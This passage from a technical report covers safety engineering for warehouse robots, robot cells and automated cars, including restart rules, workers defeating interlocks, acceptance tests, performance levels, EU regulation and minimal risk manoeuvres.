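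A person can also get into a cell without opening a gate. On 30 March 2004, a robot killed a worker who had entered its cell during operation, and investigators found the gates closed. The worker may have climbed the fence or crawled through a conveyor opening, according to the OSHA account in SafetyNow's *Warehouse automation robots AGVs and worker interaction safety fatality file*. An operator who relied on the gate signal before a restart would get no warning that someone had entered this way.

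### When a machine may resume by itself

Automatic resumption is reasonable only if a scanner covers the whole danger area and a person's presence there was the only cause of the stop. The scanner's signal stays on for as long as the person is in the area. A gate switch or a light curtain at the entrance detects only the crossing, so its signal returns to normal once the person is through, even though the person is now inside.

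The table applies this distinction to common stops. The last column is a judgement, and the standard for a particular machine may be stricter.

| Cause of the stop | What the cleared signal establishes | Resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a mobile robot's protective field | The field is empty; someone may still be beside it or above the scan plane | Automatic, after a delay and at low speed |
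| Person too close to an arm with separation monitoring | The person is far enough away, if the sensors cover the whole area | Automatic |
| Open gate or interrupted light curtain | The gate is shut or the beam is clear; the person may be on either side | Reset and separate start |
| Emergency stop | Somebody has released the button | Reset and separate start, once staff know why someone pressed it |
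| Contact with a person or an object | The contact force has gone | Reset and separate start, after someone has looked |
| Failed scanner or brake | The device reports no fault | Reset and separate start, after a test |
| Poor lighting | The reading is within its limits again | Automatic, if the robot could detect people throughout |

The second row has support in the standards. As Gao and colleagues note, ISO/TS 15066 permits an arm, under defined conditions, to resume automatically after a monitored stop in the presence of an operator. ISO 10218-2 now includes most of that document's requirements.

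#### Mobile robots

The MiR robot described at the beginning restarts automatically once its field has been clear for two seconds, because it would be impractical in a busy aisle if it needed a manual reset every time someone walked past. In those two seconds, a passer-by walking at 1.6 m/s moves 3.2 m further away.

The same rule can fail when someone is working on the robot. Suppose a box has slipped halfway off the load. A worker steps round to the side, out of the protective field, and leans over to push the box back. The scanner detects nobody, and two seconds later the robot drives off. Anyone about to touch the robot or its load should first press a stop button that requires a manual restart, and the site has to train people to do this.

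A slow start with a warning light or horn gives anyone the scanner has missed a chance to move. The warning needs to come before the movement, because a truck accelerating at 0.5 m/s² travels less than 8 cm before it reaches 0.28 m/s, the speed calculated earlier for a blow to the chest from a fully loaded truck. If the scanner does not detect the person, the truck may also keep pushing after contact.

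#### Conditions that hover around a limit

If a robot stops when the light falls below 1,000 lux and resumes as soon as it rises above 1,000, a passing cloud can make it stop and start repeatedly. A stricter condition for resuming prevents this. For example, the robot could wait until the reading has stayed above 1,200 lux for ten seconds.

Gao and colleagues' survey describes a similar rule in ThriftyDAgger, a method for sharing control between a robot and a human supervisor. The robot hands control to the supervisor when its estimated risk is high. It takes back control only when the risk has fallen below a second threshold and its own next action agrees with the supervisor's. But the method estimates the risk of failing the task, not of hurting someone, so a designer who uses the rule for a safety stop needs a different measure of risk.

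### How false stops lead staff to bypass safeguards

Each false stop in a cell can require someone to walk to the gate, check the cell, reset it and restart it. If this happens several times a shift and nobody is ever in danger, staff have a reason to disable the safeguard. Machine Design's *Defeat the Safety Interlock, Lose a Hand* (2014) lists false triggering, unreliable switches, convenience and output among the common excuses for doing so.

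A bypass also removes the protection against a restart, because opening a gate with a defeated switch neither stops the robot nor requires a reset. The robot may be still only because a part has jammed on the conveyor, and it may move as soon as the worker frees the part. In 2024, a worker in Louisville, Colorado, was clearing a bottle jam when the arm of a robotic stacker pinned the worker to a wall. The machine had no guard at the time, according to the injury report in RecallCheck's *Eldorado Artesian Springs, Inc*, which does not explain why.

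#### How common bypassing is

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) drew on 940 questionnaires about German metalworking companies, completed mainly by safety specialists. Respondents estimated that staff had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. A closer study of 202 cases found that some machines could not perform certain kinds of work without a bypass. Operators also rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did.

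A later German survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, asked 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10%. In wood and metal processing the overall figure was 39.6%. Most respondents believed that bypassing had become rarer over ten years, but the two surveys cannot confirm this because the first counted devices and the second counted machines. Both rely on estimates. DGUV also recruited its respondents at trade fairs and seminars and through the trade press and social media, which may have attracted people particularly interested in the problem.

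In the DGUV survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks in which staff bypass safeguards most often, ahead of setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Staff most often bypassed movable guards such as interlocked gates, which 45.4% of respondents said were defeated frequently or permanently. The figure was 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

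HSE, the British regulator, studied computer-controlled machine tools in *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* and found that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded bypassing interlocks as normal, though its sample was small. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) reports bypassing in 20 of 37 activities on 18 machines in Quebec. The companies chose machines and activities where they expected bypassing, so this is not a general rate. They mostly blamed the bypassing on productivity pressure.

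None of these studies counted false stops and then measured whether bypassing increased. The evidence for a link comes from the reasons people give for defeating safeguards and the tasks in which they do it. The link is plausible enough to justify a site recording false stops and defeated switches for each machine to see whether they occur together.

#### Removing the reason for a bypass

A stronger interlock switch is harder to bypass, but workers still have the same reasons to bypass it. SafeWork SA's *Dangers of bypassing safety devices* describes a case in which someone had overridden a door interlock with a home-made metal key, and the machine trapped a worker and broke their ribs. Reducing false stops removes one reason for a bypass, but many faults are real, and workers often have to watch the machine move to find them.

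In December 2022, a maintenance technician in Grand Island, Nebraska, was adjusting a spring on a robotic welding carousel and asked the operator to turn the table so he could watch. The leg of the welding robot struck his thigh, according to an injury report on RecallCheck. Both the technician and the operator knew he was there, so having the operator check for people before restarting would not have prevented the accident.

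Such work needs a special operating mode. The arm moves at 0.25 m/s at most, and only while the person inside holds down a hand-held switch called an enabling device. The person in danger then controls the movement, and the gate can stay open without a bypass. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* recommends enabling devices and reduced speed for tasks of this kind.

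Managers also influence how often staff bypass safeguards. In DGUV's survey, respondents whose managers tolerated bypassing estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% among other respondents. They were also more likely to know of a resulting accident (36.8% compared with 17.9%). Some of the difference may arise because people who know about one bypass are more likely to know about others. A manager who demands full output from a cell that stops falsely ten times a shift, and never asks how the staff achieve it, is in effect tolerating bypassing.

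## Testing the monitor and the fallback

Someone must accept a robot cell or a fleet before people work beside it. A smooth demonstration does little to inform that decision because it usually doesn't trigger the safeguards. Useful tests deliberately make something go wrong at the site itself. Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), a notice from a maker of safety equipment, says the truck standard's validation procedure aims for safe operation in the final installation environment. Results from the manufacturer's test hall are therefore not enough on their own.

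### The order of the tests

The team measures stopping distance first because every protective field and separation distance depends on it. If the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed, the team has to redraw the fields, and any detection tests it has already run are no longer valid.

#### Stopping distance

Testers should run a truck at top speed with a full load on the worst floor its envelope permits. If the site allows wet floors, the testers have to wet it. They should also test the truck empty, because on some trucks the load presses on the braked wheels and improves their grip.

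According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1 requires stopping data for robot arms at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, payload and reach. Measuring every combination takes 27 tests. The 2025 edition adds category 2 stops but exempts arms with a built-in safety function that limits the stopping time or distance. The tester sets the limit on such an arm and checks that the arm stays within it.

One stop within the protective field is weak evidence that later stops will be too. Even after ten stops under the same conditions, if stopping distance varies at random, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the next will be longer than all of them. The field therefore needs a margin beyond the longest measured stop.

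#### Test bodies

The testers then drive the truck at the two cylinders that represent a lower leg and a person lying down. They repeat this for every stored field, at the corners of the truck and beside an overhanging load. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* explains that the older European standard required only a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before it or its load touches a stationary person, so to pass, the truck must stop short of the cylinder as well as detect it.

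The standard doesn't cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. A truck can pass the standard's tests and still hit a picker who steps out from behind a rack, so the site needs its own test with a dummy at the rack ends. Muting of the truck's personnel detection also needs a test. In one case the 2020 edition lists, where there is more than half a metre of clearance on each side, the truck may travel at no more than 0.3 m/s during muting, so the tester should check that it has slowed to that speed before muting begins.

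#### Sensor and network faults

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, lists what must not happen when the power or the network fails, and this list is easy to turn into tests.

- Cut the radio link just after a stop command. The machine must still complete the stop.
- Cut the power while a gripper holds a part in the air. The part must not fall.
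- Restore the power and the network. Nothing may start unexpectedly.
- Disconnect a protective device. The machine must stop unless its protection remains fully effective.

Testers should freeze a sensor's output as well as disconnect the sensor. A frozen output is harder to detect because the controller keeps receiving the same valid-looking data from an empty aisle. ISO 10218-1 now requires countermeasures against corrupted, delayed and disguised messages, and testers can inject each of these.

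#### Deliberate envelope exits

Next, the testers take the machine out of its operating envelope, one condition at a time, with dummies in place of people. The table shows how to do this for each of the ten conditions of the warehouse envelope set out earlier.

| Condition | Deliberate exit | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Floor grip | Wet part of a closed test aisle, without telling the staff | Staff report it within the time the site has set |
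| Lighting | Switch off lamps until the reading is below 1,000 lux | Robot slows to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds |
| Load | Offer an overweight pallet, then a light one stacked too high | Robot refuses the first; staff stop the second |
| Speed near people | Place a dummy 2 m and then 1 m from the robot's path | Robot slows to 1.0 and 0.5 m/s |
| Training of people present | Send a tester without a badge to the door | Door stays locked and nobody holds it open |
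| Robots in the zone | Send a 41st robot | Fleet manager holds it at the boundary |
| Position | Move the pallets that serve as landmarks | Robot slows before its error exceeds the safe limit |
| Map | Load an old version, then move a work area without changing the map | Robot refuses the job; staff report the second change |
| Stop command | Block the acknowledgement | Sender retries three times, then the robot stops |
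| Scanner signal | Put a film over the scanner's window | Robot slows and calls maintenance |

Several rows in the table test the staff. If nobody reports the wet floor for two hours, the site fails that row, even if every robot works correctly.

#### Restart

Many of the earlier tests end in a stop, after which testers can try several kinds of restart. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. A machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention only if this creates no hazard.

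The hardest case is a dummy standing where the operator cannot see it. The Regulation requires either that the operator can make sure the danger zone is empty or that the controls prevent a start while someone is inside. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave or to prevent the start. If walking out from the far corner takes five seconds, a three-second horn is too short unless the person can reach a stop button.

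The acceptance record should include the checksum of the safety settings, a short code calculated from them, which ISO 10218-1:2025 uses to verify the configuration. If the checksum later differs, someone has changed a setting, and the tests that depended on that setting are no longer valid. A matching checksum does not rule out changes to the building or the brakes.

### What a performance level means

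A successful test shows that a safety function works today, but not how often it will fail dangerously, that is, fail to act when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1 defines each performance level (PL) by the average rate of such failures.

The examples in the table come from TÜV Rheinland and from IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee.

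| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | One in 10,000 hours | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 100,000 hours | Control of a truck's parking brake |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | One in about 330,000 hours | Emergency stop of a robot cell |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 1 million hours | Protective stop of a robot cell; a truck's personnel detection and brake control |
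| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 10 million hours | |

#### How architecture and diagnostics earn a level

A single channel consists of a sensor, some logic and a switch that cuts the motor power. If it fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous operation on average, its rate is 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours, which is only PL b. Even a channel that fails dangerously once a century reaches only PL c.

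A second, independent channel adds much less protection if nothing tests it. Over 20 years, an untested channel has a 49% chance of failing, and two have a 24% chance of both failing, because the first failure stays hidden until the second. If a daily test found every fault, both channels would have to fail on the same day for protection to be lost, which would happen less than once in a billion hours.

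No test finds every fault, and some faults, such as a surge in a shared power supply, disable both channels together. If 2% of failures disabled both channels, the function would fail about once in 13 million hours, no matter how good the daily test was.

ISO 13849-1 sorts these architectures into categories, which are separate from the stop categories. Categories B and 1 have one channel, and category 2 adds a periodic test of that channel. In category 3, no single fault disables the function, usually because there are two channels. Category 4 must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults. Designers commonly reach PL d with category 3.

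A buyer can check the performance level claimed for a safety function. Hartmann and colleagues report that the handbook for a robot built to the 2025 standard must state each safety function's performance level, failure rate and diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous faults its self-tests detect). The standard also includes a table of almost 19 pages that matches each design requirement to ways of checking it, and a buyer can ask for a completed copy.

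#### What the truck standard requires

The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 lists 27 safety functions with a minimum performance level (PL) for each. Personnel detection and brake control both need PL d. If each only just met the PL d limit on the rate of dangerous failures, the two together could fail at twice that rate, so a buyer should ask for the failure rate of the whole chain from scanner to brake. TÜV Rheinland points out that the standard sets no level for steering, although the tolerable speed depends on the direction of travel.

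According to Pilz, the 2023 edition has more detailed requirements for the active detection field. It also describes the conditions for driving faster in restricted zones, which include a detailed hazard analysis and additional safeguards.

#### From one rule to many in robot cells

Until 2025, ISO 10218 generally required PL d and category 3 for every safety-related control function. The new Part 2 sets a default level for each function. Protective stops, enabling devices and speed reduction still have PL d, but the emergency stop has PL c. The lower level is defensible because an emergency stop only backs up the other safeguards. Designers may depart from a default if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment, and a buyer who finds a level below the default should ask to read that assessment.

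Part 1 now divides robot arms into two classes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, an arm is in Class I if it has a mass of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. Its safety functions need only PL b, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d. All other arms are in Class II, and their safety functions need PL d. The small ABB arm described earlier is in Class II because its mass is more than 50 kg.

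The class describes the arm without its tool, so the integrator still has to assess the finished application.

### Why operating hours cannot prove a failure rate

A manufacturer might offer a long record without dangerous failures in place of an analysis. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

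e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

To demonstrate a dangerous failure rate below one per million hours, a fleet has to run for three million hours without such a failure. With 100 trucks at 6,000 hours a year, that takes five years. One failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or almost eight years.

Amazon's planned first trial of Negri's design, with 10 robots for 30 days, would produce at most 7,200 operating hours. Even with no dangerous failures, the trial would not rule out a rate of one every 2,400 hours, which is too high for PL a. The trial is still worth running because it may uncover design errors.

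The formula overstates the evidence from real records. A scanner that has stopped detecting people causes no accident in an empty aisle, so hours without an accident count as evidence only if someone would have discovered the failure. A software update can also change the failure rate, and few trucks will run the same version for five years.

Operating experience can disprove a claimed performance level much faster than it can confirm one. If a safety function met PL d, the probability of three or more dangerous failures in its first 100,000 hours would be at most about 1 in 6,500. A site that sees three in that time should stop relying on the stated level.

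### What to report for monitors without a performance level

A learned monitor usually has no performance level, and neither does a light sensor that slows a robot in the dark. The person accepting the system can use four measures to judge it instead. The runway experiment counted images, but one envelope exit can last for hundreds of images, so a site should count exits and stops.

- **Missed exits.** The report should give the number of misses and trials for each row of the envelope table. Even 300 trials without a miss leave room for a true miss rate of about 1%.
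- **False stops per shift.** These have to come from ordinary work, with its dust, sunlight and passers-by. A rate per robot may look harmless until someone multiplies it by 40.
- **Time from exit to standstill.** The clock starts when the condition stops holding, which may be well before the monitor reacts. If a monitor takes 1 second and the example truck then brakes from 2 m/s at 1.5 m/s², the total is 2.3 seconds and 3.3 m. The longest time matters more than the average.
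- **Share of fallbacks that complete.** A truck that was supposed to clear a fire door and stopped halfway has not completed its fallback, even if it hit nobody.

All four figures must come from the same settings. With the humanoid monitor described earlier, a small change of threshold nearly eliminated the misses but caused many more false alarms. A supplier who quoted the better figure from each setting would be claiming a combination that the monitor did not achieve at either one.

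The site should use the safety argument to set its limits before the tests. If a person can reach the danger in two seconds, a stop that takes 2.3 seconds is a failure, however rare it is.

Trials alone cannot show that such a monitor meets PL d. If the system leaves its operating envelope once per eight-hour shift, testers would need about 375,000 trials without a miss to show that the monitor misses fewer than one exit per million hours. Until better evidence exists, the monitor can supplement a safety-rated stop but should not replace it.

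### Who is answerable

The manufacturer supplies stopping data and performance levels, the integrator tests the finished installation, and the site keeps the floor, the map and the staff's training as they were at acceptance. This division is much like that of the duties in the American R15.08 series, which *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie et al., 2025) summarises.

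Under the EU Machinery Regulation, by contrast, a manufacturer is anyone who markets a machine under their own name or builds one for their own use. Machines arranged to work as an integral whole count as one machine. An integrator who combines an arm, a gripper and a conveyor into a cell is therefore normally its manufacturer, as is a factory that builds its own cell.

A site can also become a manufacturer later if it adds a machine and a new risk analysis identifies new or greater hazards for the whole system, according to HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment.

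The Regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or new measures for stability or strength. A map change like the one before the 2019 pallet accident might not meet this definition if the truck's existing safeguards were adequate for the new area, but someone would still have to check that they were.

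### The EU Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Older documents may give 14 January, the date before a correction in July 2023, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Machines placed on the market under the Directive before 20 January 2027 may remain in circulation.

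In September 2026, the EU listed the new ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the listing is under the old Directive, so the buyer of a robot placed on the market after 20 January 2027 should ask which standards the EU has listed under the Regulation.

#### Autonomous mobile machinery

The Regulation adds requirements for driverless mobile machines. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, describes two of them.

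- The machine must send information and alerts to a human supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.
- It must travel safely within a defined working area, including on its way to charge its batteries.

Both requirements need separate tests. A tester can trigger a fault and measure how long the alert takes to reach the supervisor, then cut the connection and check that the truck still stops for a cylinder. A tester can also order the truck to a safe position while a dummy blocks its path.

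#### Self-evolving safety components

Under the Regulation's stricter approval procedure, an outside organisation called a notified body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes the wording, which also covers such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

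Industry associations complained that the meaning of this wording was still unsettled. It may or may not include a person detector that learned from data but no longer changes after delivery. They asked for at least 24 more months before the AI provisions applied. European trade unions objected in November 2025, arguing that these machines count as high-risk for good reason. By March 2026, the associations had dropped the AI request and were asking only to delay the cybersecurity rules until December 2027. The amendments published by late July 2026 included neither delay.

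#### The link with the AI Act

A learned safety component could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where those high-risk rules no longer apply directly. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP.

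The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety components without these detailed requirements for up to 18 months. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use those listed under the AI Act to show conformity.

The 2026 law also narrows what the AI Act treats as a safety function. Whether a system counts depends on the provider's stated purpose, and one intended solely to improve performance or convenience does not. A supplier could describe a spill-detecting camera as an efficiency aid while the site uses it to justify a higher speed. The person accepting the system should compare the supplier's stated purpose with the safety argument and refuse the higher speed if they don't match.

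## How road vehicles fall back, and what has gone wrong

A warehouse truck that leaves its operating envelope can usually stop where it is. If a car stops on a motorway, the traffic behind may hit it. An automated car therefore needs to detect the border of its operational design domain (ODD) early and have somewhere to stop.

### From the ODD border to a standstill

Brettin and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen at the border.

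- The car detects the border in advance and hands over to a person as planned.
- It detects the border and begins a minimal risk manoeuvre while it is still inside the ODD.
- It does not detect the border and drives on.

In the last case, the car leaves its operating envelope without detecting that it has done so. It may seem to drive normally for a while, but nobody has designed its fallback for these conditions, so whether it can stop safely after a fault may depend on luck.

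A handover takes a lot of road. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h gives its user ten seconds to take over. If the user does not respond, the car brakes gently at 2.5 m/s². It covers 278 m while waiting and 154 m while braking, so it has to detect the edge of its operating envelope about 430 m ahead to stop before reaching it. A map can give that much warning of a long-planned construction site, but not of a sudden cloudburst.

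ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) sets minimum requirements for the minimal-risk manoeuvre in light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It treats the manoeuvre as a last resort for when the system cannot continue driving, so a temporary stop inside the ODD does not count as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The car should stop in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest, and it may break a traffic rule to do so. Collision avoidance keeps running throughout. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself, unlike a warehouse robot that sets off again when its protective field is clear.

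The standard has detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres.

- In a straight stop, the car brakes and stays stable.
- In an in-lane stop, the car also has to keep its sideways position within a tolerance, so that it stays in its lane.

A planned second part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) covers stops on the road shoulder, but *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) still describes it as a draft. China has meanwhile mandated a more demanding manoeuvre. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, its standard GB 44721:2026 requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

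ISO 23793-1 does not cover how a car detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. A car could therefore pass every test in the standard and still begin the manoeuvre too late or not at all. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 causes and sorted them into three groups: failures within the ODD, such as a software error or a lost radio connection; reaching the limits of the ODD; and events the designers did not consider.

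### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the vehicle-standards forum of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance on the road. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

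The rules exist in two versions, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, to suit countries with different approval systems. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that both divide automated features into two classes. An ADSF-1 feature can ask a user to take over, but must first check that the user is ready. If nobody responds, the vehicle has to stop by itself. An ADSF-2 feature has no such user to fall back on.

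The UN texts call the result a "mitigated risk condition". The draft in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to this condition. The new term is more accurate because it does not suggest that the remaining risk is as low as possible.

The rules state when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it must get there or where it must stop. Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a full stop with the parking brake on. It lists the vehicle's lane, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking spot as examples of where the vehicle might stop. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* proposed requiring both classes to aim for a safe location and comply with traffic rules after leaving the ODD. That is stricter than ISO 23793-1, which allows a traffic violation if it lowers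 the risk.

This freedom is deliberate. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. So two approved cars may stop in different places after the same fault, and each manufacturer has to justify its choice.

### Ranking the places to stop

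Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, treat the minimal risk condition as a way of keeping a car inside its operational design domain, because a car that can no longer meet the domain's conditions stops driving. A car with one dirty camera can do much more than a car that has lost its steering, so they argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different degradations.

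As Kröger and Brettin summarise their criteria, whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often cars have to use it, how dangerous the position is, and how quickly someone resolves it. A simple formula can combine these:

R = f × (m + r × t)

Here f is the number of stops per million kilometres, m is the risk of the manoeuvre itself, r is the risk per minute in the stopped position, and t is the number of minutes until someone moves the car.

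Suppose a stop in a traffic lane carries 20 units of risk a minute and a stop on the shoulder carries 1. If a crew clears the lane in 5 minutes but takes 2 hours to reach a car on the shoulder, the totals are 100 and 120 units, before adding the risk of the manoeuvre. A fast recovery service can matter as much as a better stopping place. False stops also add risk under the formula, so stops on the shoulder that look harmless become a problem if the fleet makes thousands of them.

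The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a similar ranking, which runs from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park and the front of a hospital emergency department. It also proposed separating two meanings of "minimal risk condition". The attainable condition is the best the car can reach with whatever still works. The expected condition is the best a fully working driving system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road.

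- If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder. A stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition.
- If a blizzard blocks a narrow road, the two are again the same.
- If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may be unable to check its path to the shoulder. The lane is then the attainable condition, but the shoulder is still the expected one, so the driving system has failed.

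The Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that without this distinction, a developer could call any stop a minimal risk condition. A system that can only stop in its lane would then qualify as Level 4, because it always reaches the best state it can. The proposal's weakness is that someone has to decide which parts belong to the driving system. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either the system or the vehicle.

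The UN guidance includes stopping in a lane among its examples but doesn't make this distinction. A buyer can still ask a manufacturer what share of stops end in a traffic lane and how many of those happened because the driving system itself had failed.

### Moving the car after it has stopped

Most work on minimal risk manoeuvres covers only the period until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin examine what happens next for privately owned cars. Under EU rules, the car may leave its stopped condition only after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to take part, so a car that restarted after self-checks alone might satisfy the EU wording but not the standard.

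National rules also differ. In Germany, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres the car proposes and must suggest another if the car asks for one. In Switzerland, if the automated system cannot move the car away, only a driver on site may move it.

The remote operator's decision is hardest when a fault has stopped the car in a motorway lane. Staying there is dangerous, but driving the damaged car to the shoulder may be worse. The connection could fail on the way, the car could swerve into the next lane, or other drivers who expected it to stay still could react too late. The operator also depends mainly on the car's own sensors, which may be part of the fault, and may have to decide quickly after hours without incident.

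Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their causes as trees of yes-or-no questions, in two sessions with at most eight participants. The trees have no probabilities, so they can help find a missing procedure but not rank the options. In most cases the car could stop, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design conditions, which would be a missed exit.

They conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks, and suggest preventing that choice by narrowing the ODD. A car would then stay off any road where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave it in an unacceptable place, even if it could drive that road well. This would be a severe restriction for motorways without a shoulder. Fleets face a further problem because one shoulder may not have room for several stopped cars.

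### When the remote driver loses the connection

Operators often present remote driving as the solution when a vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD. Brettin and colleagues show what can go wrong with an automated car at a construction site.

1. The car reaches the site, which its own system cannot handle, and calls a remote driver.
2. The remote driver steers it between the barriers.
3. Halfway through, the radio link fails.
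4. The remote driver has lost control, and the car's own system is outside its ODD. Nothing on board was designed to stop the car well in this place.

The car might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. The car's own system cannot be relied on to make the minimal risk manoeuvre, because it asked for help when it could not deal with the site. The remote driver therefore has a reliable backup only where the car has little need for a remote driver.

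A second radio link only reduces the problem, because the connection still depends on masts and network traffic outside the car manufacturer's control. Other researchers have proposed planning routes only where reception is good, or requiring a clear corridor ahead that is long enough for the car to brake. The corridor protects whatever is ahead of the car but does not address the risk from vehicles behind it.

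#### Why braking in a straight line is not enough

Brettin and colleagues report that, in the straight-line braking simulation described at the beginning, a rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would.

Suppose two cars, one following the other, are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and both brake at 6 m/s². If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car covers 20.8 m before it starts to slow, but the gap is only 13.9 m. It hits the first car at about 33 km/h. Gentler braking by the first car helps only if the second driver brakes harder than the first car. If both brake equally hard, the second driver always needs a gap at least as long as the distance covered while reacting.

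BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remotely operated vehicles, likewise describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". It calls for vehicles to have enough self-driving ability to complete a minimal risk manoeuvre when the remote link fails.

#### A dedicated fallback as the limit

Brettin and colleagues propose giving the car a separate system whose only task is to reach a minimal risk condition without the remote driver. This system's abilities set the limits of a "teleoperation ODD". For example, a remote driver may take the car through roadworks only if the fallback system could stop it safely there. At those limits, the remote driver hands control back to the automated system, or the fallback system takes over while it can still bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

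With this arrangement, a lost connection interrupts the trip but no longer has to endanger anyone. The developer can then treat connection quality as an ordinary quality issue and does not have to prove that a public mobile network very rarely fails.

Under this proposal, remote driving can no longer extend the ODD without limit, because the fallback system must interpret the same barriers, diversions and workers that led the manufacturer to exclude roadworks. Its task is easier, since it only has to find a good place to stop, but a narrow diversion may not have one. The proposal is a concept with a worked example, so it is still unclear whether anyone can build such a system for difficult sites. The proposal also conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which defines the minimal-risk manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system and rules out a dedicated system.

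Brettin and colleagues mention possible exceptions, such as moving a car when a passenger is in imminent danger. Leaving the teleoperation ODD is still unsafe in that case, but staying put may be more dangerous.

### The incident record

Fallbacks can fail in three ways. The car may fail to detect that it has left its operating envelope, it may detect this but choose the wrong fallback, or it may stop as designed and cause harm by being stationary. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 reports from news outlets, a California hearing, a court case and San Francisco's transport agency. Some reports cover repeated events, and one involves a delivery robot. The last column below is a judgement based on these short descriptions.

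| Report | What happened | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2022 | A car drove at night without headlights, and after police stopped it, briefly moved off again | Missed exit |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Robotaxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses and light rail | Harmful stop |
| North Beach, San Francisco, 2023 | About ten robotaxis stopped at once in narrow streets and could not move | Harmful stop |
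| California hearing, 2024 | Cars stopped suddenly, impeding traffic and causing accidents | Harmful stop |
| California hearing, 2024 | A car blocked emergency vehicles on the way to a mass shooting | Harmful stop |
| California hearing, 2024 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires | Missed exit |
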